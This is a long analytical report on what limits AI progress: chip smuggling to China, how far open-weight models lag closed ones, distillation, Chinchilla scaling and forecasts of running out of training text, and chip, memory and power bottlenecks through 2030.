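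Later evidence also points to large volumes. A September 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* compares customs records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The difference is consistent with smuggling but doesn't prove it. That month, C4ADS (2026), a research group that studies illicit trade, published findings from six months of government records and wrote that they almost certainly understate the number of diverted chips.

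Chinese companies can also use chips without importing them. Engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of training data, planning to train models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune (2025) summarised. American rules generally allow Chinese customers to rent computing power abroad, and the smuggling estimates don't include this rented computing power.

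If a third of China's AI compute was smuggled, smuggling raised the total by half. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of newly sold AI chips grows about 2.5-fold a year worldwide. At that rate, a 50% increase takes about five months. So smuggling has weakened the controls without cancelling them. The effect of the remaining shortage depends on how performance is measured. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that compute controls only delay a rival on measures that have an upper limit, but can preserve a gap on measures that have none.

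### How far behind open-weight models are

The best evidence on AI rivals comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and test. Most of the leading ones now come from Chinese companies with much less compute than the American leaders. Epoch AI compares them with closed models on its Capabilities Index (ECI) and lists narrower comparisons in *Open-weight models*. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran its own tests of hacking ability for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. Lyptus Research estimated time horizons for hacking tasks in a study covered by The Decoder.

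| Measure | Period | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| ECI | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI cyber tests | models from January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AISI cyber tests | models from April to June 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Lyptus cyber time horizon | 2026 | 5.7 months |
| Furniture assembly from photos | September 2026 | about 7 months |
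| ECI for cyber tasks only | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The four-month figure favors the open models. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best open model and finds the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. If the open model's score must be strictly higher, the lag is six months. This also explains why the four-month figure doesn't match the arithmetic at the start of the section. At 15 points a year, a four-month lag implies a gap of 5 points, but Epoch AI measured 8, which is much closer to the 7.5 points implied by a six-month lag.

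The true gap may be even larger. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. Leading American companies also don't always release their best models.

AISI's results suggest that the lag is longer on longer tasks. On 70 narrow tasks, such as finding and exploiting a single weakness, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model from nearly seven months earlier. Small differences in reliability could explain this if they add up over many steps, but AISI treats the evidence from the simulated networks as weaker because it has far fewer networks than narrow tasks. The networks also had no active defenders.

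When a capability grows exponentially, a rival that stays a fixed time behind the leader falls further behind in absolute terms. Lyptus Research found that the cyber time horizon has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and that open models coincidentally lag the best closed models by the same 5.7 months. The closed models could therefore handle tasks about twice as long as the open models could. If both figures hold, that ratio will be the same in two years, but the difference in hours will be almost 20 times as large.

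Judgements about China as a whole vary for similar reasons. In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put China 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivalled the leading American ones on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Both can be true, since a model can match the leaders on general benchmarks and still be well behind in hacking.

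### How rivals keep up with less compute

In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). At Gundlach and colleagues' growth rates, a leader's effective compute grows tenfold in about ten and a half months, so rivals with a tenth of the compute and the same methods should be that far behind. Open-weight models are only four to six months behind on the ECI. The leader's effective compute grows by a factor of 2.4 to 3.7 in that time, so rivals must be making up the remaining factor of roughly 3 to 4 in some other way. This calculation is rough because companies also use compute for experiments and for serving customers.

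Better research probably doesn't explain how smaller companies catch up. A shortage of compute may push them to be efficient, and DeepSeek has invented several widely admired methods. But experiments also need compute, and richer companies can pay researchers more. Epoch AI points out that Google and OpenAI developed many of the largest advances, including reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

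Copying published or leaked methods takes fewer resources than inventing them. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several other companies had their own within months. Copying still takes time, because even a company that understood a new method on the day of release might need three months to train a model with it. Leaders can also copy their rivals, most easily when the rivals publish their models.

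Training on a leader's outputs helps the follower much more than the leader. In this technique, often called distillation, a company trains its own model on a leading model's answers to a large number of questions. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. About 4 billion tokens of output are enough to pass on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning ability, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. Epoch AI weakly guesses that distillation makes a tenfold compute gap several times smaller, a reduction about the size of the missing factor.

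Distillation has limits. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition, while models distilled from it scored 72.6% with 32 billion parameters, 55.5% with 7 billion, and 28.9% with 1.5 billion. Leaders can also stop rivals from distilling their best models by keeping those models to themselves or to selected customers.

Cheaper hardware helps anyone with a fixed budget, but slowly. At 1.4 times as much compute per dollar each year, a tenfold gain takes almost seven years. Adding algorithmic progress of 2.8 times a year shortens that to about 20 months. These gains, together with distillation, help explain an August 2025 finding listed by Epoch AI that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the leading models within a year.

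A rival can catch up with a stalled leader through copying and distillation, but then it has nothing left to copy. It needs its own methods or more compute to overtake the leader.

### Whether the gap has been closing

The gap has not closed on general measures in recent years. Between the two periods that Epoch AI compared, the average ECI lag went from three months to four, and the gap in ECI scores went from about 7 points to 8. The later score gap has a 90% interval of 7 to 11 points, so the change could easily be noise. Epoch AI describes the lag as roughly constant and suggests this is because the difference in compute didn't change much either.

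The lag has varied widely around that average. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which uses a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, an open model took more than a year to match GPT-4. OpenAI then moved well ahead in September 2024 with its first reasoning model, and DeepSeek released the first really capable open one four months later. New methods seem to open a gap, which then narrows as others learn to use them. Someone who measured the gap only while it narrowed would wrongly conclude that rivals were about to catch up.

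This may apply to the narrowing that AISI found in cyber capabilities. The closed models that the open ones matched came out in February 2026 or earlier. In April two new closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen, and AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat them. In October Epoch AI reported a lag of six to seven months. That is longer than AISI's best figure, but the tests differ, so it doesn't prove that the lag has grown again.

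Rivals that remain behind at the frontier can still take customers from the leader on easier tasks, because the remaining difference matters less for much everyday work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that the open models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's models so profitable. Mozilla's technology chief told Axios that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and cost up to 50 times less. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far.

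The gap between American and Chinese AI companies could widen over the next two or three years. American companies are building far larger data centres than Chinese companies can fill with chips, and they can use their best models to speed up their own research. Zhipu's chief executive, Tang Jie, has said that the gap may be growing.

The leaders have not slowed, so this record offers no direct evidence of what happens when they do. The best ECI score rose from 150 in August 2025 to 166 in September 2026, or about 15 points a year. The measured lags suggest that if frontier progress stopped, the best open-weight models would catch up on general benchmarks within about half a year. But rivals were getting more compute every year over the period those lags cover. Catching up would take longer if a chip shortage slowed the leaders and export controls left rivals with even fewer chips.

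## Training data as the limiting input for language models

The supply of text for training language models grows far more slowly than computing power. Export controls keep chips from Chinese companies in particular, but a shortage of text would hold back every developer, because they all draw on the same public web. Researchers at Epoch AI have twice estimated when developers would use up this text. Their first date passed in 2024 without a stall, and the range in their second forecast did not begin until 2026.

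### The Chinchilla formula with fixed data

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. A token is on average about 0.8 of an English word. They fitted this formula to the models' final losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E, estimated at 1.69, is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. A/N^α is the extra loss from limited model size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited data. The published values are A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

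Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, so a developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between a larger model and more data. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Most developers at the time were enlarging their models while still using around 300 billion tokens. To test the idea, the team trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla beat an earlier model with 280 billion parameters on a wide range of tests, using the same amount of compute.

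If developers could never get more than Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, the data term would stay at 0.163. With 70 billion parameters, the size term is 0.083, so the loss is 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Using ten times the parameters lowers the size term to 0.038 and the loss to 1.89. Using a hundred times the parameters lowers the size term to 0.017 and the loss to 1.87, but takes a hundred times Chinchilla's compute. In this formula, the loss can't fall below 1.85 however large the model gets, because adding parameters doesn't reduce the data term. If developers could instead spread that hundredfold compute over ten times the parameters and ten times the data, the loss would fall to 1.81.

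### Corrections to the formula

The published coefficients turned out to fit the experiments badly. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, read 240 of the results off the colours in one of the original figures and fitted the formula again. Part of the problem was rounding. Shortening β from 0.2849 to 0.28 raises the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The original fitting program had also stopped before it reached the best values, as one of the original authors confirmed. With 1.4 trillion tokens, the three sets of coefficients give these losses:

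| Parameters | As published | Before rounding | Refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.94 | 1.92 | 1.97 |
| 700 billion | 1.89 | 1.87 | 1.93 |
| 7 trillion | 1.87 | 1.85 | 1.91 |
| Unlimited | 1.85 | 1.84 | 1.89 |

A larger model can gain about 0.08 in each case, so the corrections don't change the basic result, but they do lower the estimated benefit of more data. Chinchilla's data term is only 0.075 in the refit, less than half the published value. The published coefficients also implied that the best use of compute was about 70 tokens per parameter. The refit gives about 20, the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues used.

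The values for 7 trillion parameters are the least reliable, because a model that size would have only one training token for every five parameters. In the original experiments, some models with very little data for their size had losses up to 70% higher than others with similar compute. Besiroglu and colleagues could not explain this and left the five most extreme runs out of their fit. Enlarging a model without adding data may therefore stop helping sooner than the table suggests.

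The formula's shape is also in doubt. Because it adds the two terms, it implies that extra data lowers the loss by the same amount in a small model as in a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) found in *Skaling* that the formula works well for models in normal proportions but errs by several percent when size and data are far out of balance. They raise the sum of the two terms to a fitted power, so that growing both together helps more than the plain sum allows. This cut the average error from 5.2% to 0.7% on their runs with the largest models and the most data, but they had only three such runs, and the error barely changed on seven comparable runs by another group. The two formulas also give best ratios of tokens to parameters that differ by a factor of 100 at the scale of today's leading models.

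### Forecasts of when the text runs out

In *Will we run out of ML data?* (November 2022), Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues predicted that developers would exhaust high-quality text before 2026, with a median date in 2024. They expected low-quality text to last until some time between 2030 and 2050.

To estimate the supply of high-quality text, *Will we run out of data?* (2022) examined three datasets that developers had used for large models. About half of the content came from the web, and most of the rest was books, scientific papers, news and code. The study estimated how many words of digitised books, scientific papers and public code existed, and assumed that these would make up 30 to 50% of a high-quality dataset. This gave a total of 9 trillion words, growing by 4 to 5% a year. The largest dataset at the time had about 2 trillion words, and dataset sizes had been doubling every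 16 months.

Epoch AI polled some of its staff, and their answers averaged about a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040.

In a revised forecast from June 2024, *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated the usable stock at 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. They gave an 80% chance that developers would be using all of it at some point between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028.

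Two discoveries account for most of the increase from the earlier estimate of about 10 trillion tokens. The first, that carefully filtered web text can train a model better than curated books and papers, raised the estimate about fivefold. The second, that a model can train on the same text several times without much harm, raised it by a further factor of two to five.

They estimated demand as an equal mix of two projections. One extended the past growth of datasets, and the other started from the compute that developers were likely to have. At 20 tokens per parameter and 6 operations per parameter per token, C operations call for

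D = √(20·C/6)

tokens. When compute quadruples, the demand for data therefore doubles. Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, used 15 trillion tokens. The estimated stock is 20 times that, or a little over four doublings. If compute quadruples every year, as it has recently, developers reach the limit in 2028, the same year as the median forecast.

The date when text runs out depends on how developers use their compute. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that twenty tokens per parameter is best only for reaching the lowest loss on a given training budget. Developers often train a smaller model on more text because it is cheaper to run. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 used about ten times the standard ratio. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that if every leading developer used five times the ratio, the text would run out in 2027, and at a hundred times it would already have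 run out in 2025. But the incentive to go that far may be weaker than it seems. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) reports that formulas fitted at ordinary ratios overestimate how much extra data helps at extreme ones.

Disagreement over the best ratio adds further uncertainty. Data demand grows with the square root of the ratio, so a 100-fold error in the ratio would cause a tenfold error in the number of tokens needed and move the date by about three years.

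Developers could also keep enlarging their models after the text runs out. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that this would provide gains equivalent to up to 100 times more compute before progress reached a plateau. Besiroglu and colleagues' coefficients give about 80 times. With compute quadrupling each year, either figure amounts to roughly three more years of progress, at a declining rate.

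### Getting more from the same text

Repeating the data is the oldest workaround. In 2023 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that a few passes through the same text are nearly as good as fresh text, but that each further pass adds less. Under their formula, the loss falls with every pass. In practice it eventually rises again because the model overfits, memorising its training text instead of learning patterns that carry over to new text.

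In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) tested how much a developer with unlimited compute could get out of a fixed amount of text, using only 200 million tokens from the web. They first tried the usual approach of making more passes over the data and training larger models. This soon stopped helping, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The lowest loss they reached with this approach was 3.75.

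They then increased weight decay, a setting that pulls the parameters towards zero during training and makes it harder for a model to memorise. The best value for their larger models was about 30 times the standard one. With this change, larger models were consistently better, and the fitted loss curve levelled off at 3.43. They also trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions. Extrapolating this method to infinitely many infinitely large models gave a loss of 3.17. The usual approach would have needed 5.17 times as much text to match it.

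The figure of 5.17 is a theoretical limit that would require training infinitely many models. The best group actually trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, performed as well as the usual approach would with 3.75 times as much text. This large gain comes on top of the gain from repetition, because the usual approach already included several passes over the text. But it took thousands of times the compute that the Chinchilla rule would assign to 200 million tokens, and a developer with hundreds of trillions of tokens could not get enough compute to do anything similar.

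Some of the extra compute is needed only once, during training. Kim and colleagues used a group of eight models to generate text, then trained a single small model on it together with the original text. This model kept 83% of the group's advantage and took an eighth as much compute to run. In another test, eight models trained further on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three sets of math problems, compared with 39.2% for one model trained on 73 billion tokens. About half of the eight models' improvement over an ordinary model trained on the same 4 billion tokens came from a smaller batch size and repeated data. The model trained on 73 billion tokens didn't have these changes, so the comparison somewhat overstates the data saved.

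More recent gains have been smaller. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) started from Kim and colleagues' method and also trained each model on copies of the text with random tokens hidden, so that it would rely less on exact wording. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters, the loss fell from 3.347 to 3.317. They estimate that this improvement is equivalent to training on about 1.3 times as much text. The largest benchmark gain was ten percentage points on a set of yes-or-no questions, but it means little because the baseline model scored 45%, which is worse than guessing.

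In an experiment with five sizes of model and four amounts of training text, large models lost more from a shortage of text than small ones did. Under the Chinchilla formula, a shortage would hurt models of every size equally. This difference matters for forecasting. When fitted to results from the three smaller amounts of text and used to predict results for the largest, the Chinchilla formula had a typical error of 0.031, compared with 0.006 for a formula in which the effect of data depends on model size.

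If demand for text doubles every year, cutting the amount needed by a factor of 5.17 postpones the shortage by 2.4 years, and cutting it by a factor of 1.3 postpones it by less than five months. These estimates are optimistic because Kim and colleagues tested their method on at most 1.6 billion tokens, and Llama 3 used over 9,000 times as many. Their curves suggest that the saving persists with more text, but extrapolating that far provides only weak evidence.

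### Text that models generate

Models can also produce text. In 2024 OpenAI's models reportedly generated 100 billion words a day, or about 36 trillion a year. By comparison, according to the 2024 version of Villalobos and colleagues' paper, ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would write 70 trillion words in a year, and their wages would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

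When developers train one model on another's output and repeat the process, the quality of the text declines. Models reproduce common patterns more reliably than rare ones, so the text becomes more uniform and less realistic, and errors accumulate. Semafor described an experiment in which a language model from Meta got worse in this way.

Mixing in human text prevents much of the damage. Kim and colleagues had a 300-million-parameter model generate text, then trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of this text and the original 200 million tokens of human text. The new model was clearly better than the first. The generated text contained no new facts about the world, but it helped the new model learn more from the human text. Synthetic text of this kind therefore can't replace human text altogether.

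### Learning from answers that can be checked

Developers can also use reinforcement learning where a program can tell whether an answer is right. The model attempts a problem many times, the program scores the attempts, and training makes successful kinds of attempt more likely. The model can then learn things that appear in no human text. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself, and AlphaGeometry learned to solve geometry problems purely from synthetic data. Developers have since trained reasoning models in a similar way on mathematics and programming.

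Reinforcement learning loosens the limit on text, but it uses a lot of compute for each thing the model learns. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts needs about a thousand attempts to produce one success to learn from, and if it never succeeds, it learns nothing. Each attempt may run to thousands of tokens and end in a single pass or fail, whereas ordinary text gives the model something to learn at every token. Reinforcement learning also requires problems that are neither too easy nor too hard, with checks that the model can't cheat.

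In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues were unsure whether success in mathematics and programming would carry over to work that is harder to check. A program can run code in seconds, but it can't reliably assess a legal strategy or a business plan.

### How the forecasts stand in late 2026

The 2022 forecast by Villalobos and colleagues was about right on demand but underestimated supply. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 12 trillion words, which is more than the 9 trillion words they had counted as the stock of high-quality text. Developers passed this limit in 2024, the median year of the forecast. Progress did not stall, because ordinary web text was good enough once developers had filtered it.

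It's too early to judge the 2024 forecast because its range runs until 2032. In June 2026, Xu and colleagues still described training with too little text as "likely" in the future. Outsiders may not notice when it happens, because developers don't report dataset sizes for some of their largest models.

Capability did not stall either, and the best ECI score was still rising in September 2026. This is only weak evidence that text is still plentiful, since reinforcement learning could have kept scores rising even if extra text had stopped helping. Benchmarks also consist mostly of tasks with checkable answers, where reinforcement learning works best, so progress on other work could be much slower without this showing in the index.

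Some people expect text to become the limit because it grows much more slowly than training compute. Kim and colleagues put the growth of web text at 3% a year, compared with a fourfold increase in compute. Access to text is also getting worse. The journalist Jones (2024), in *The AI revolution is running out of data. What can researchers do?*, reported a sharp rise in the number of websites that block AI companies' crawlers. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that adding private text from social media and messaging apps might raise the total stock to 3 quadrillion tokens, which would delay the limit by only about a year and a half. Using that text would also violate people's privacy on a huge scale.

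Others think the problem will solve itself. One of Jones's sources doubted that anyone at the large AI companies was panicking. Sam Altman has said that a shortage won't matter much if models can generate useful data. The forecasters were closer to this view than the headlines suggested. Fortune (2024) presented the shortage forecast in 2024 as a bottleneck that could soon hurt OpenAI, and Besiroglu compared the use of text to a gold rush that depletes a finite resource. Yet he, Villalobos and their colleagues predicted in their paper that developers would probably overcome the shortage, because they would spend more on alternatives as text became scarce.

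The record so far favours those who expected progress to continue. Public text probably isn't limiting the leading models in late 2026. If it becomes the limit around 2028, a slowdown is more likely than a plateau, because developers could still enlarge their models and use text more efficiently. How long those measures would keep working is much less certain, since researchers have tested most of them only on very small amounts of data.

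### Which data may be scarce now

In 2022 Villalobos and colleagues noted that human-labeled data might become a bottleneck, even though developers need much less of it than raw text. The same applies to expert demonstrations, such as a surgeon's reasoning about a difficult case. Developers can buy useful amounts of these. At 40 words a minute, about 670 people working full time could type 4 billion tokens in a year, as much as Kim and colleagues used in their mathematics experiment. Real experts would need far longer because they think before they write, but for a large AI company the obstacle is cost.

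Training environments are simulated workplaces where a model attempts tasks and a program scores the results. Besiroglu has left Epoch AI to co-lead Mechanize, a start-up that builds them, so at least some people who know the field well expect high demand. Many teams can build environments at the same time, as with the American rubber plants, so a shortage should ease within a few years if developers pay enough.

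Spending could show whether either kind of data has become the limit. In 2024 AI companies spent far more on compute than on data, and Villalobos and colleagues expected this to reverse if data became the bottleneck. A rise in the share of budgets spent on experts and environments would be a better warning of a data limit than a count of tokens on the web.

Feedback from the physical world is harder to get than feedback from software. Suppose a model needs 10,000 scored attempts to improve at some task. If scoring each attempt takes a one-minute software test, a thousand machines can finish in ten minutes. If it takes a month-long laboratory experiment, a hundred laboratories working without a break would need more than eight years. Better simulations could replace some of these experiments, but only where scientists already understand the system well enough to simulate it. In drug development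 or materials science, slow experiments are therefore more likely than a shortage of text to limit progress in the long term. Models could keep improving at mathematics and programming for years while improving much more slowly in these fields.

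## Chips, memory, electricity and money as limits on computing power

Developers can collect text from the web cheaply, but someone has to manufacture computing hardware, house it, supply it with electricity and pay for all of this in advance. These steps take different lengths of time to expand, so the one that holds back the rest can change from year to year.

### From chip design to data centre

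Companies such as Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design AI chips. Nearly all of these designs go to TSMC, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. TSMC makes the processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, using extreme-ultraviolet machines that only ASML builds. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that feeds data to the processor, and ship it to TSMC. TSMC then packages the dies and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because ordinary packaging can't fit enough connections between them.

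The H100, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of computing power, draws 700 watts by itself. With its share of the data centre's cooling, networking and other equipment, it needs about 1,700 watts.

In an essay on how compute grows, Epoch AI estimated how long most of these steps take. The figures for the grid, transformers, and gas and solar plants come from its 2024 study of AI scaling.

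| Step | Usual time |
|---|---|
| Buying tens of thousands of chips | about 6 months |
| Building a data centre | 1–2 years |
| Building a gas or solar power plant | under 2 years |
| Getting a large transformer | up to 2 years |
| Expanding an existing chip factory | about 2 years |
| Building a new advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |
| Connecting a new power plant to the US grid | about 5 years |
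| Building a transmission line | about 10 years |

Packaging and memory can sometimes expand faster. TSMC planned to more than double its advanced packaging capacity during 2024. Analysts expected output of high-bandwidth memory to double or triple that year, largely because manufacturers were switching production lines from ordinary memory. They can do this only until they run out of suitable lines.

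Many of the steps can run at the same time, so a company often waits only as long as the longest step takes. Some companies are also much faster than average. For example, xAI built Colossus, a data centre with over 100,000 H100s, in 122 days.

A company can avoid the wait for a grid connection by buying electricity directly from a power plant next door, but few plants have much to spare. When Amazon sought 960 megawatts from a nuclear plant beside its data centres in Pennsylvania, two utilities tried to limit it to 300, arguing that the arrangement let Amazon avoid paying its share of the grid's costs.

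### Epoch AI's forecast for 2030

In its 2024 study, Epoch AI estimated how large a single training run could be by 2030. The largest runs at the time used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and training compute was growing fourfold a year. At that rate, the largest runs would reach about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP after six more years. Epoch AI separately estimated the largest run possible under each of four limits: the supply of electricity, the supply of chips, the supply of data, and the time chips need to communicate.

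Epoch AI estimated the power needed for a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by scaling up from Llama 3.1. Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100s, which need 27 megawatts at 1,700 watts each. The larger run would use 5,000 times as much computation. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, shorter number formats to double the efficiency again, and training runs to last three times as long. Together these changes cut the power requirement by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or roughly 6 gigawatts (GW).

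To estimate the supply, Epoch AI took the capacity of all US data centres, about 40 GW, and assumed 15% growth a year, which gives 90 GW in 2030. Other uses would need 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. The company with the largest share might control a third of that and devote 80% of its share, about 8 GW, to one training run. This would be enough if the company could train one model at several sites at once, since a single campus would probably have only 1 to 5 GW.

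The result is very sensitive to the growth rate because it depends on the difference between two large numbers. If total capacity grew by 10% a year instead of 15%, about 12 GW would be left for AI, compared with about 60 GW if it grew by 20%.

Epoch AI assumed that chip production would grow by 30 to 100% a year, as fast as packaging and memory, the steps that most limited production in 2024. In the median case, one company could devote the equivalent of 100 million H100s to a training run. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP needs about 20 million.

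Communication delay limits training because a model learns from one batch of text at a time, and the chips have to exchange results after each batch. Suppose a loop of optical fibre 11,000 kilometres long connects data centres across the United States. A signal takes about 55 milliseconds to go round, and an exchange takes two rounds, or 110 milliseconds, so about 240 million exchanges fit into 300 days. With 60 million tokens per batch, the model could train on about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ tokens. At the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, that training run would use 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. The delays between chips inside one data centre are much shorter, but they occur at every layer of the model and lead to a somewhat lower limit.

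| Input | Supply in 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power at several sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100 equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Communication delay | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, so training compute could keep growing at its recent rate until then. It expected electricity to become the limit first and chips second.

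These wide ranges translate into much smaller differences in when a limit will bind. The top of the range for power at several sites is 100 times the bottom, but at fourfold growth a year, that gap is only about 3.3 years. The order in which the limits will bind is much less certain, because the ranges for power and chips mostly overlap. Epoch AI also thought that power would be easier to expand than chip production. It calculated that paying for their own gas-fired power plants would add only about 20% to the cost of AI companies' chips, rising to 40% by 2030.

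The study covered only what would be technically possible. The chips and data centres for such a run would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and Epoch AI left open whether anyone would pay.

### How the forecast has held up

The largest known training run since the study, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. That is ten times the 2024 record. At fourfold growth per year, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months, so Grok 4 roughly fits the trend. Outsiders know little about more recent runs because the leading companies rarely disclose their compute.

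Chip production has also grown about as expected. The study assumed that 30 to 100% more chips would be made each year and that chips would get 44% faster each year, so the total computing power produced would grow by a factor of 1.9 to 2.9 annually. Since 2024 it has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year.

Power has been easier to get than the study assumed. Its central estimate would give the company with the largest share about 10 GW in 2030. OpenAI had 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 and forecast a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If OpenAI meets its forecast, it will reach the study's figure three years early. The energy efficiency of chips is also improving by about 40% a year, compared with the 28% the study assumed. Over six years, efficiency would increase 7.5-fold instead of fourfold.

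A single site may still run short of power later. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) extrapolated the growth of the largest machines and projected that the leading one in 2030 would need 2 million chips, $200 billion and 9 GW. That is almost twice the power that the 2024 study estimated one campus could get.

### From packaging to memory

So far, chip components have limited computing power more than electricity has, though the limiting component has changed over time. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates how much of the world's supply of these components Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon use. In late 2024 and early 2025, the four companies used nearly all of TSMC's advanced packaging capacity. Their share fell to 80–85% as TSMC added more.

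Memory then became the limit. The four companies' share of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) jumped in early 2025 because export controls had shut out Chinese buyers and the four needed much more HBM for their newer chips. By the second half of the year they were using nearly all of the world's supply. In December 2025 a Micron executive called the shortage "the most significant disconnect between demand and supply" in his 25 years in the industry. Micron sells memory and so has reason to exaggerate the shortage, but some buyers reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and even for its extreme-ultraviolet machines. Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027.

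Spending on components has shifted in the same way. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of the component cost of AI chips rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, while packaging's share fell from 19% to 15%. Total spending on components grew from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.

| Component | Share of cost, early 2024 | Share of cost, late 2025 |
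|---|---|---|
| Memory | 52% (48–56%) | 63% (60–67%) |
| Packaging | 19% (14–24%) | 15% (11–19%) |
| Processor dies | 14% (12–17%) | 13% (10–16%) |
| Other parts | 15% (13–18%) | 10% (8–10%) |

The ranges reflect uncertainty about each component's own cost. If the estimates for the other components are also wrong, memory's share could have been as high as 62% at the start and as low as 54% at the end, so the increase is likely but not certain.

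Economic theory predicts that an input's share of spending will rise as it becomes a bottleneck, but memory's share also rose because newer chips contain more of it, and would have risen even at constant prices. Packaging limited production of the whole chip even though it cost far less than memory, so a forecaster who looked only for the most expensive part would have missed that bottleneck.

The supply of processor dies may be the next limit. In 2024 and 2025 the four companies used only about 11% of the world's most advanced chipmaking capacity. They could get more by outbidding the makers of phones and laptops, without waiting for new factories, but only until AI uses most of the capacity. If total capacity grows by 15% a year and AI companies double their use every year, they will need all of it in about four years. If their use grows by 30% a year instead, it will take about 18 years.

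Electricity shortages are mainly local. Companies need sites that already have a large power connection and permits, because they can't get these quickly for an empty field. Anthropic and its partner Fluidstack, which leases data centres, have responded by using sites from several developers at once. Politics can add to the delay, especially for new transmission lines.

### How fast computing power is growing

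Epoch AI has published several growth rates, which seem to conflict:

| What is growing | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of the chips sold each quarter | about 6-fold | 2023 |
| Computing power of the chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold | since 2024 |
| Total computing power of all AI chips | 3.3-fold | since 2022 |
| Computing power of the largest data centre | 3.3-fold | since August 2024 |
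| Electrical capacity of the largest data centre | 2.3-fold | since mid-2024 |

The first two rows come from an October 2026 finding by Epoch AI. Growth was unusually fast in 2023 because Nvidia had just introduced the H100 and demand surged after ChatGPT's release. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant, and part of any slowdown could be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. The most recent data on Google's chips suggest no slowdown, since Epoch AI reports that the computing power of Broadcom's shipments of them doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

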